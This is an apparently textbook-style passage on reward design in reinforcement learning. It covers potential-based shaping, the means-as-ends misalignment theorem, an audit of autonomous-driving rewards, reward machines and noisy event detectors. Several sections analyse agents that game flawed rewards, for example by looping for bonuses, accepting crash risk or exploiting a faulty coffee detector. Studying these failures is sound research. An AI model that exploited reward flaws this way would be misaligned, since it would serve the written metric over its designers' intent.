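The proof is mostly cancellation. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

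The first step contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. Every other potential between the start and the end cancels likewise, which is why mathematicians call the sum telescoping. If the designer sets the potential to zero in every state that ends the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This amount depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did. All policies from that start lose or gain the same amount, so their order stays the same, from best to worst. (In a task that never ends, the potentials must be bounded, so that $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero.)

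Klassen gives the proof in terms of actions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best expected return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It equals the expected value of the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the best $Q^*$ in the next state. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

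This is the same equation for the shaped task, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. Shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action in a state, so the best action does not change.

In the coffee example, the potential could start at 0, rise by 0.1 for each step closer to the desk, and return to 0 on delivery. A first step forward then adds 0.099 to the reward. The step back subtracts 0.1, which is worth 0.099 after one step of discounting, so pacing gains nothing. The direct route collects small bonuses along the way and loses 0.7 on its last step, and these sum to zero after discounting. Its return is therefore the 0.923 from the delivery, which is higher than the return from pacing.

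*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still yield a positive bonus. However, no policy can raise its total return by looping. The converse of the theorem is that, if the designer knows nothing about the task's transitions or rewards, this is the only form of transition-based bonus that is sure to be safe, apart from rescaling the whole reward. A bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular task.

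A bonus that the agent can earn only once gives it no reason to go round in circles. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), such a bonus can still change which route is best, but bonuses given at every step are more dangerous because they can favour longer episodes. The rewards studied in that paper were written by language models and didn't have the potential-based form, so they were not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

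Under the theorem, shaping preserves the ranking given by the original reward, which may differ from the designer's own ranking. If the delivery reward doesn't account for the vase, the shaped reward won't either. Potential-based shaping prevents a hint from creating a new specification gap, but it doesn't fix existing ones.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem does not cover how well an agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with $\Phi$ as its first estimate of how good each state is. Shaping therefore helps learning when $\Phi$ is a good estimate, but can hinder it when the estimate is poor.

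In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested distance-based shaping rewards in two small gridworlds. The agent saw only the cells around it and had to find the single opening in a line of wall or lava. In 20 runs, they gave the agent a bonus for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal and no penalty for moving away. None of the 20 agents learned the task. Nearly every final test episode contained a loop, and an episode that ran out of time accumulated about 11 in bonuses, whereas the reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. When they put the same distance signal into potential-based form, 17 of 20 agents learned the task.

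The safe form of shaping also misled agents early in training. On the lava task, with the larger of two fields of view, 53% of early training episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping. The potential was negative everywhere except in states that ended the episode, where it had to be zero. Falling into lava halfway along the path therefore gave an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. The bonus cancels out over a whole episode, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent early in training responds to the immediate reward.

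A potential that measured distance around the obstacles did much better on the lava task, with an average success rate over training of 0.84, against 0.56 without shaping. But on the wall task with the smaller field of view, three of ten agents with this potential went round in loops and never learned the task, while all ten unshaped agents learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that a small per-step bonus in the shaping formula was responsible. When they reversed its sign, two of ten agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

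*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping made a simulated humanoid robot learn only marginally faster, but made learning much less sensitive to the scale of the shaping terms. The reduced sensitivity may be more useful than the added speed, given how designers tend to choose weights.

### Treating means as ends

The potential $\Phi$ works best when it matches the true value of each state, meaning the future reward an agent can expect from there. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that rewarding the agent directly for being in valuable states can produce the worst possible outcome, even when the designer adds only a little of that value to the reward.

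The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and reaches an instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there it can either stay or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step, so the agent should always move on. Staying in the instrumental state forever averages −1, the lowest average any policy can get.

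Let $r$ be the true reward and $V_*$ the value of each state: the expected future reward above the long-run average when the agent acts optimally. A written reward $\hat r$ conflates the two to degree $\beta$ if, after shifting and rescaling,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

The theorem holds for any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, every policy that is optimal under $\hat r$ gets a true average reward of −1.

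With $M = 20$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the numbers are as follows (values are relative to the common state).

| State | True reward $r$ | Value $V_*$ | Written reward $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 18.63 | 0.96 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

The written reward still gives the goal a far higher value than anything else. But an agent that keeps moving reaches the goal only about once in a hundred steps, so it averages 0.21 per step under the written reward, while an agent that stays in the instrumental state earns 0.96 at every step. Under the true reward, their averages are 0.19 and −1, respectively. In this case, any $\beta$ above about 0.061 causes the failure.

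Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have high value and are easy to visit often, but their reward is well below average.

The boat race is broadly similar, since a boat can finish only once but can hit targets repeatedly. The theorem covers only the three-state example. The paper leaves a more general result to future work and says that real rewards will probably mix means and ends less neatly than its definition requires. The example still shows that rewarding useful steps can do harm even when the reward for the final goal is much larger. It also shows why Ng, Harada and Russell rewarded *changes* in potential. Using $V_*$ as a potential makes learning easier without changing the best policy, but using it as a reward can leave the agent stopped one step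 short of the goal.

### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues looked for errors like these in 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten in detail and asked their authors for missing information. The audit has eight checks. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the others is a warning.

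| Check | What they found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 accepted more than a drunk teenage driver poses |
| Can the agent learn a loophole? | No blatant case; one racing car kept to the middle of the track |
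| Is an attribute missing? | A warning, with passenger comfort as the example |
| Does it count an attribute twice? | A warning, with crashes and repair bills as the example |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 papers whose authors described the process |
| Is the published task description incomplete? | Yes, in 9 of the 10 papers examined in detail |

The shaping rewards rewarded cars for overtaking or steering straight and penalized them for changing lanes. All of these depend on how a car drives instead of the results, and each can easily encourage bad driving. For example, a car that avoids changing lanes will also avoid moving away from an erratic driver. Of the ten papers examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. The auditors acknowledge that deciding what counts as shaping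 takes some judgment when nobody has written down the true reward.

Comparing a crash with staying parked depends less on judgment. The comparison could be made for nine of the ten rewards, because a collision was impossible in the tenth task. One system, CIRL, received a reward equal to its speed in km/h every tenth of a second and lost 100 for hitting a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, it would earn that back in less than two tenths of a second. The auditors estimated that a 1 km trip under this reward returned 36,000 if completed, 16,900 if it ended in a crash halfway, and 0 if the car never left.

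Two rewards passed this test. For a system that learned to cross intersections, the returns were 0.8 for crossing, −1 for waiting until time ran out and −10.1 for a crash. These give an indifference point of 0.835, or one crash every 0.11 km. The strictest of the nine, from a system called LeTS-Drive, allowed one crash every 1.02 km. (The appendix prints its crash return as −515.71, but the reward as defined earlier in the same appendices gives about −2,342, and that is the value consistent with the published result.)

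For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk teenage drivers. They multiplied the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, an estimate of the added risk from drinking over the legal limit. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drivers would count as acceptable. The estimate is rough, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

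The audit has some limitations. One of the seven rewards that ranked the crash higher came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The auditors also had to assume speeds and route lengths, and they added up rewards without discounting, although most of the systems trained with $\gamma = 0.99$. Discounting would often make the problem worse, because with steps of a tenth of a second, the penalty for a crash 30 seconds away shrinks to about 5% of its full value.

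A designer might choose a mild crash penalty because beginners crash constantly, and a realistic penalty could teach the car never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a better starting policy, or separate and careful shaping, can address this. A penalty mild enough for a beginner is also too mild for a competent driver, so it would have to rise as the car improved, but the definition of the task should not depend on the agent's current skill. They suggest fixing the true penalty first, then starting training with a lower one and gradually raising it to the true value. Once it reaches that value, the leniency no longer affects which policy is best. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2022 method that similarly phases out its shaping rewards by the end of training.

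This answers the objection in principle. If a car still crashes too often when the full penalty arrives, the designer would want it to stop driving. Whether the method reliably produces a car that drives well is an empirical question that the audit left to future work.

The audit's percentages describe papers published up to about 2020. Later reviews have surveyed driving rewards, but none appears to have repeated the eight checks. Abouelazm and colleagues found in 2024 that designers still tuned weights by hand and often left out comfort. The only systematic way they found to validate a reward was the eight checks, which they considered impractical to apply by hand in a domain as complex as driving. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) catalogues the reward designs in around 100 papers that use CARLA.

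Software can do some of the checking. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) combines a model of the car with a model of its reward and uses a program to search for violations of stated rules. One rule requires the comfort reward to fall whenever the car accelerates or turns too sharply. If the program finds a case where it doesn't, the designer can correct the reward before training begins. The designer still has to think of the rule, and someone has to choose the threshold for "too sharply", which here is 80% of the car's maximum.

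## Tasks written as automata

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Most hand-written rewards have this form, but some tasks can't be expressed in it, so their specifications have a gap whatever reward values the designer chooses.

### Tasks with no Markov reward

Suppose a robot visits two rooms in turn and leaves either tea or coffee in each. The designer wants one of each and doesn't mind which room gets which. If the state records only the room, a Markov reward comes down to four numbers: $x_T$ and $x_C$ for tea and coffee in the first room, and $y_T$ and $y_C$ in the second. The two acceptable policies have a combined return of

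$$(x_T + \gamma y_C) + (x_C + \gamma y_T) = (x_T + \gamma y_T) + (x_C + \gamma y_C).$$

The right-hand side is the combined return of the two unacceptable policies, tea twice and coffee twice. The two acceptable policies therefore can't each have a higher return than both unacceptable ones.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an abstract example of this kind and proves that some sets of acceptable policies cannot be expressed with a Markov reward. In another example, a robot on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. The paper also proves similar results for rankings of policies and rankings of trajectories.

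*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives the exact condition. A set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if the designer can describe it by listing the allowed actions for each state separately. In the example, each room's list would have to include both drinks, which would also allow tea in both rooms.

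Abel and colleagues give an efficient method that finds a Markov reward for a given set of acceptable policies or shows that none exists. They tried it on random sets of policies, 200 at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

This limit matters less if one good policy is enough. The designer can require tea in the first room and coffee in the second by giving 0 for those actions and −1 for any others, and loses only some flexibility. A reward with several dimensions also helps, since Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that it can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

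Tasks that depend on history are a bigger problem. For example, a robot starts in the middle of a corridor, with coffee at the left end and an office at the right end, and should fetch the coffee and then deliver it to the office. If the state is only the robot's position, the robot gets the same reward for reaching the office with or without the coffee, so it goes straight there. A policy based only on position also can't distinguish the robot's first time in the middle, when it should go left, from its second, when it should keep going right.

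Both difficulties disappear if the state also records whether the robot is carrying coffee. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* similarly notes that a simple procedure for constructing states resolves one of the counterexamples from 2021. The limits of Markov rewards therefore depend on how the state is described, and a designer who can add memory to the state can often get around them.

### Reward machines

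A reward machine adds this memory in a systematic way. It is a finite automaton, meaning a device with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them as it reads inputs. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, start from a set $\mathcal{P}$ of propositions, which are named events such as "coffee picked up". A labelling function $L(s, a, s')$ returns the set of propositions that are true at each step. The machine itself is a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r\rangle$:

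- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, and $u_0$ is the one it starts in.
- $F$ is a set of terminal states, which end the episode.
- $\delta_u$ is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and the set of true propositions, and gives the next machine state.
- $\delta_r$ is the reward function. In the simple version used below, it takes the same two inputs and gives a number.

(In the general version, $\delta_r$ gives a whole reward function for each machine state, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot uses.)

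At each step the agent moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the labelling function produces $\sigma_t = L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, and the machine responds:

$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u(u_t, \sigma_t), \qquad r_{t+1} = \delta_r(u_t, \sigma_t).$$

The same move in the office can now earn different rewards at different times, so the reward isn't Markov if the state is only $s$. It is Markov if the state is the pair $(s, u)$. The transition probabilities for pairs are

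$$p'\big((s', u') \mid (s, u), a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u\big(u, L(s,a,s')\big),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

until the machine reaches a terminal state. Both the next pair and the reward depend only on the current pair and the action, so the result is an ordinary Markov decision process and any standard learning algorithm can run on it. The cost is a larger state space. An office with 108 squares and a machine with two working states make 216 pairs.

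### The office gridworld

The standard example is an office on a grid, with a coffee machine, a mail room, an office to deliver to, four marked locations (A, B, C and D), and decorations that break if the agent steps on them. The task is to deliver coffee without breaking a decoration. The automaton needs two working states, $u_0$ (no coffee yet) and $u_1$ (coffee in hand).

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
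|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | Decoration broken | End | 0 |
| $u_0$ | Coffee, no decoration broken | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | Neither | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | Decoration broken | End | 0 |
| $u_1$ | Office, no decoration broken | End | 1 |
| $u_1$ | Neither | $u_1$ | 0 |

Only the fifth row gives a reward. Suppose, as in the earlier vase example, that $\gamma = 0.9$ and there are two routes. Both pass the coffee machine at step 2. The short route breaks a decoration at step 4 and would reach the office at step 8, while the long one breaks nothing and reaches it at step 12.

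On both routes, the machine moves to $u_1$ at step 2. On the short route, the episode ends at step 4 with a return of 0. On the long route, the machine stays in $u_1$ through step 11 and gives a reward of 1 at step 12, for a return of $0.9^{12} \approx 0.282$, so the agent takes the long route. With a plain reward, the designer had to find a penalty above 0.226 to get this result, but the machine needs no penalty because a robot that breaks a decoration can never collect the delivery reward.

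Deleting the decoration proposition changes the row that gives the reward to "office" and removes the two rows that ended the episode early. The short route then reaches the office at step 8 and earns $0.9^{8} \approx 0.430$, so the agent can again break things without penalty. The rest of the machine is unchanged and still correctly requires coffee before delivery.

Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may forget to penalise unwanted changes, and write that reward machines "in general do not address this problem". Even the complete machine has a smaller gap, because breaking a decoration and standing still forever both earn 0. If decorations blocked every route to the office, the agent would have no reason to leave them intact.

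### What the designer decides

A designer writing a reward machine must choose the propositions, the transitions, a default for unlisted events, the rewards, and when the episode ends. Each choice can create a different kind of specification gap.

An event with no proposition can't affect a simple reward machine. In the paper that introduced reward machines, *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) draw a machine for delivering coffee and mail that doesn't mention decorations. Their supplement describes the same task as delivering both "without breaking any decoration". The drawing may be simplified for readers, but a robot that learned from it would have no reason to avoid the decorations. The designer also has to write the labelling function, which takes manual work for each environment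 and task (Krug and Neider, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*).

The transitions determine which orders of events count. The coffee-and-mail machine accepts either order, so the agent picks whichever is quicker, even if the designer would rather have the mail collected first so that the coffee doesn't get cold, an example from *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023). A designer can also impose too much order. An earlier formalism for a Minecraft-like game required a fixed sequence for each task, such as iron, then wood, then the factory to make a bridge, although the iron and wood could come in either order. Transitions must also handle events that happen together. In the 2018 coffee machine, the transition that gives the reward fires on "office" whatever else is true, while the later version requires "office and no decoration". The two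 machines agree on the published map, but they would differ if there were a decoration, such as a plant, in the office doorway.

The office has eight propositions, so each machine state has to respond to $2^8 = 256$ possible sets of events. Designers list only some of them and choose a default for the rest. *ARM-FM* (2025), a system in which language models write reward machines, instructs its critic to gather irrelevant events into one "else" transition that stays in the same state. It also tells the critic to look for missing edge cases, which is sensible because "else" makes a machine formally complete even though it ignores every event that nobody thought about. If unlisted events instead ended the episode as a failure, a robot would fail its coffee delivery for walking past location A.

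A third default can accidentally reward failure. The 2018 definition attaches each reward to a pair of machine states, not to an event. If a programmer sends both successful deliveries and unlisted events from $u_1$ to the same terminal state, they must share one reward, so stepping on a plant earns the same reward of 1 as a delivery. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also attaches rewards to pairs of states, but its definition prevents this mistake by having separate accepting and rejecting states.

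The rewards determine how much risk the agent accepts, as they did for cars. Suppose the short route breaks the decoration with probability $q$. Its expected return is then $0.430\,(1 - q)$, which is higher than 0.282 whenever $q$ is below about 0.34, so the agent would accept a one-in-three chance of breaking the decoration to save four steps.

Hahn and colleagues describe a robot that patrols four corner rooms and earns a reward for each completed round. A wire dangles between rooms A and B. The robot can go the long way round or try to fix the wire, which has a 1/5 probability of disabling the robot. If all legs of the patrol are equally long and the repair takes no time, a safe round takes six legs and a short one takes four. A robot that survives the repair therefore completes 1.5 times as many rounds. Since it survives with probability 4/5, the risky plan earns on average 1.2 times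 as much as the safe one. Discounting makes the difference larger. The automaton describes a round correctly. The gap arises because the agent maximises average reward, while the designer wants a robot that keeps patrolling.

Their remedy ranks two objectives. The agent first maximises the probability of completing rounds forever, then uses the discounted reward to choose among the policies that do this best. They suggest the same approach for the boat race, with finishing as the first objective and points as the second. This would rule out circling forever, but an agent could still circle for a thousand laps before finishing, because the first objective only requires it to finish eventually.

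*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows that the mismatch between discounted reward and the probability of success is general. The result covers tasks written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always avoid obstacles". If the translation cannot modify the environment and the transition probabilities are unknown, no method can turn every such task into a discounted reward machine without sometimes changing which policies are best.

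The designer's last decision is when to end the episode. The 2018 definition has no terminal states. After the delivery, its machine for the coffee task stays in a state that gives no reward, so the robot can break decorations on the way back without penalty. The later version ends the episode at delivery, which removes the problem in a simulation, but a real robot still has to leave the office. Ending the episode after a failure can also make failure the better option. If the designer adds a penalty of more than 0.125 per step (ignoring discounting), a robot that has no shortcut does better by breaking the decoration at step 4 than by delivering the coffee at step 12, because the penalties stop when the episode ends.

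### Counting and retracing

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can store only a fixed amount of information about the past. More precisely, it can distinguish between histories only if regular expressions can describe the difference. Regular expressions are patterns built from sequences, alternatives and repetition, so they can express "patrol A, B, C and D over and over" and "coffee and mail in either order", but not "make as many coffees as there were letters" when the number of letters has no upper limit.

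*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the machine. Each transition can raise or lower a counter by a fixed amount, and can depend on whether the counter is zero. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each person who has mail, and delivers everything. The automaton for this task needs two counters and three working states (collect, make coffee, deliver), however much mail arrives.

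A plain reward machine can do this job only up to a chosen maximum count, and it needs a separate state for each combination of stage and count. Bester and colleagues had to write complex algorithms to generate these machines, and found them hard to write and to check for correctness. This is a reason to expect fewer mistakes with the shorter automaton, although they didn't measure designers' mistakes. With two counters, such an automaton can in principle carry out any computation.

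Counters are awkward for tasks that require remembering an order. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen et al., 2025) instead adds a stack, a list in which the machine can read and remove only the top item. The paper's main example is a maze where the agent must find a treasure and then return by exactly the path it took. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in. As the agent returns, the machine checks that each new move reverses the one on top of the stack, then removes that top item.

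A counter can store the path only as a single enormous number. With four possible directions, there are about 1.1 trillion possible paths of 20 moves. With the stack, the agent needs to see only the top item to know its next move. Agents that saw only the top item learned the task in all three test mazes, the largest of which was 20 by 20. Agents that saw the entire stack solved only the smallest maze. One of the two kinds of agent with counters also solved only the smallest, and the other solved none. The slow updating of such large numbers probably put the counting agents at a disadvantage, because episodes had a real-time limit. Varricchione and colleagues recommend choosing between counters and stacks case by case.

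These extensions let designers write down requirements they already had in mind but couldn't express before. They don't supply requirements the designer left out, so a counter for coffees still won't detect a broken decoration.

### Faster learning

Reward machines also speed up learning, which was a main reason for inventing them. An ordinary reward function gives the agent only a number at each step, but with a reward machine the agent can see how that number is computed, so it can work out what the same move would have earned at every other stage of the task. A robot that wanders into the office without coffee gets no reward, but it can still learn how to get there for when it does have coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these inferred experiences counterfactual experiences, and prove that using them doesn't stop a standard table-based learner from reaching an optimal policy.

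The gains were largest when rewards were rare. In one test, a simulated cheetah-like robot earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points, minus a small penalty for using force. With counterfactual experiences, it completed an average of 9 laps per episode by the end of training. With a method that learned a separate policy for each transition in the machine, it completed about 6, because the robot ran at full speed to each end without preparing to turn around. The standard algorithm, which received the machine's current state but made no other use of the machine, did no better than random even after 30 million steps.

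In another task, the robot had to reach a distant point through a chain of stages. The separate policies worked best, and the robot arrived in under 90 steps. With counterfactual experiences, it arrived in 120 steps, but only in some runs.

The extra updates take computing time. With counterfactual experiences, the average run time rose from 2.5 to 11.9 seconds for a single task in the office, and from 1.3 to 49.2 minutes for ten tasks in the Minecraft-like world. The extra computation is usually worthwhile if trying things out in the environment takes a lot of time or money.

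A reward machine can speed up learning even if the designer doesn't write it. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a program inferred the machine from the agent's experience as it learned. In an office world, the agent reached the optimal policy within 150,000 steps, while two competing methods were at 60% of the optimal reward after 200,000. These gains don't depend on whether the machine matches the intended objective. If the machine omitted the decorations, for example, the agent would learn the destructive route faster.

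A program can also calculate a shaping reward directly from the machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues used the potential-based form, which sped up two of their three methods in the gridworlds but didn't help in the continuous tasks. As a side effect, it rewards the agent for breaking decorations in the coffee task, because all terminal states must have the same potential. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent immediately receives 0.9 for breaking one before it has the coffee and 1.0 for breaking one afterwards. As in the lava task, the bonus doesn't change the best policy but may mislead an agent early in training.

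## Event detectors and the vocabulary of an automaton

A reward machine gets all its information about the world from its labelling function. When the function returns "office", the machine moves to its next state, regardless of what is happening there. A run can go wrong because the vocabulary lacks a proposition for something that matters, because a proposition covers too much, or because the detector makes a mistake.

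In the coffee task, a machine with no proposition for broken decorations can't react to breakages, however good the robot's sensors are.

A loosely defined proposition is harder to notice. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* defines a coffee task in which the robot gets coffee by standing on the coffee machine's square and delivers it by then standing on the office square. This is harmless in a gridworld that contains only positions. In a real building, a robot that spilled the coffee on the way or arrived at an empty office would also complete the task. A designer who wants a person to receive the coffee needs an event such as "someone takes the cup".

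A detector can err even when the event is well defined. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to notice red lights. Slush may cover its camera, the sun may dazzle it, or a truck may block its view.

To find the fault, the designer can take a run that the machine wrongly accepted and ask a person to label each step by hand, following the written definitions. If the machine rejects the run with these labels, the detector was at fault. If the machine still accepts it, a better sensor won't help, and the designer has to tighten a definition or add a proposition. (The choice between those two is partly a matter of taste. "Delivered" could mean "at the office with someone there", or the machine could require "office" and "someone there" separately.)

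### How small errors add up

Suppose a detector falsely reports coffee on 1% of steps, and each error is independent of the others. The probability of at least one false report in 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

With a plain reward, a false report affects the reward for one step. A false report to a reward machine moves it from $u_0$ to $u_1$, where it stays, so the robot can collect the delivery reward by walking into the office without coffee. A missed event often does less damage, because the robot can go back and try again.

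False reports matter more when the event is rare. In one example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning*, a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both on squares with a coffee machine and on squares without one. Only 2 of the 108 squares have a coffee machine. Out of 10,800 visits to random squares, the sensor fires on 198 of the 200 visits to a coffee machine and on 106 of the other 10,600. So when it fires, the probability that the square has a coffee machine is only $198/304 \approx 0.65$.

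Detector errors can make the correct automaton a poor choice. When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, an automaton learned from noisy data outperformed the correct handwritten one. With the handwritten automaton, each step added a little to the estimated probability that the robot had already finished, so episodes could end too early. This probability rose more slowly with the learned automaton.

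### When training leads the agent to the errors

These calculations assume that errors are unrelated to what the agent does, but training changes which states the agent visits. Suppose the coffee detector makes only one mistake: it always reports coffee at a square with a red wastebasket. It is right on 107 of the 108 squares. If the route past the wastebasket to the office takes 6 steps and the route past the coffee machine takes 12, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ they earn

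$$0.9^{6} \approx 0.53 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^{12} \approx 0.28.$$

A well-trained robot goes to the wastebasket every time and never delivers coffee. A robot wandering at random would occasionally deliver some, so training has made the robot worse than chance at the real task. A detector's accuracy on randomly chosen states is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on the states a trained agent tends to visit.

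Random errors are less useful to the agent because it has to wait for one. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1% rate of false reports, a robot that stands in the office until the detector reports coffee has an expected return of about 0.49, which is more than it would get from a real delivery that takes over 70 steps.

A detector can also mislead an agent that is rewarded only for real events. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, trained a mining robot to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot couldn't tell gold from iron pyrite and had only an estimated probability that each square held gold. For one nearby square that held pyrite, the estimate was 0.6. The training reward depended on real gold, so the robot got nothing for digging up pyrite.

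One version of the robot treated any estimate of at least 0.5 as a yes. It often dug at the pyrite square and went straight to the depot. This was probably because real gold and this pyrite both put its record of the task in the state "gold collected", so rewards for real gold made digging up pyrite look worthwhile too. The behaviour scored badly on the reward, so it isn't strictly specification gaming.

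In another task, a car had to drive through an intersection, collect a package and return. Its camera faced forwards, so it couldn't see the traffic light when it reversed. The version that rounded its estimates to yes or no often ran the red light in reverse, because it rounded its estimate for the unseen light to "not red" and discarded the uncertainty.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

Instead of rounding, an agent can keep a probability for each state of the reward machine. Let $b_t(u)$ be its belief at step $t$ that the machine is in state $u$, and let $P_t(\sigma)$ be the estimated probability that $\sigma$ is the true set of propositions at that step. The simplest update is

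$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u}\;\sum_{\sigma:\,\delta_u(u,\sigma)=u'} P_t(\sigma)\, b_t(u).$$

It adds up the probabilities of all the ways the machine could have reached $u'$. If the coffee sensor fires once, the belief in $u_1$ rises from almost 0 to 0.65. The policy receives these probabilities as input, so it can learn to look for more coffee before going to the office.

This update treats every reading as new evidence, which can fail badly. Suppose the mining robot digs at a square it thinks has a 0.3 chance of holding gold. Its belief that it has gold is 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two, and $1 - 0.7^k$ after $k$ digs, which passes 0.97 at the tenth. But either every dig at that square yields gold or none does, so the belief should have stayed at 0.3. The same formula gave 0.63 for the coffee detector, where it was correct because the errors were independent. In the experiments, robots with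 this update dug at the same square over and over.

A household robot made a similar mistake. It had to make sure three kitchen chores were done, and each had a one-in-three chance of being done already. The robot often stayed in the foyer, where it couldn't see the kitchen, while its belief that the chores were done kept rising. After ten steps, the formula gives a probability of 0.98 for each chore, when it should still be one third.

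In a small grid, the agent can avoid this by counting only its first dig at each square. With this rule, the robot in the mine dug at several different squares before going to the depot. The rule doesn't work for a robot that never returns to exactly the same state. In 2024, Li and colleagues instead used a neural network that predicts the automaton's state from the whole history of observations. Their agents did about as well as agents with perfect labels in all four test environments.

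The network needs many examples with correct answers. For each of the three larger environments, the researchers collected 2,000 episodes labelled with the machine's true state. They note that a network trained for one machine may predict poorly when some transitions rarely appear in the data. For the coffee robot, breaking a decoration might be one of these rare transitions.

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) introduced a method that learns the machine itself from noisy labels, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning* extended it to continuous environments. The extended version makes some strong assumptions about what the agent is told:

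- The agent knows how often each sensor misses its event and how often it fires falsely.
- Each sensor provides information only about its own event.
- A reliable signal, perhaps from a human supervisor, shows when the episode has ended and whether the agent succeeded.

The last assumption amounts to a perfect detector for the whole task. With it, the learned machines did about as well as handwritten ones in most tests. When sensor readings were 80% reliable, agents could learn to visit up to three locations in order. Performance began to fall at four locations and dropped sharply at five.

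The method also keeps the simple update, so if a robot stays on one square while the coffee sensor keeps firing, its belief rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* acknowledges this but reports little practical effect in its experiments.

### A test with known error rates

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) improves the update by adding knowledge about which events can happen together. In its grid world, every object has both a colour and a shape, so a detector that reports "red" but no shape has probably made a mistake. In a worked example, "red" alone raises the belief that the agent has reached a red object to only 0.06, whereas "red" and "circle" together raise it to 0.84.

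Simple tracking treats every label as correct. In one test, each label was flipped at random with a fixed probability. The agent had to visit six objects, with red ones before blue and blue before green.

| Labels flipped | Episodes where simple tracking lost the true state | Success, simple tracking | Success, basic belief | Success, belief with added knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
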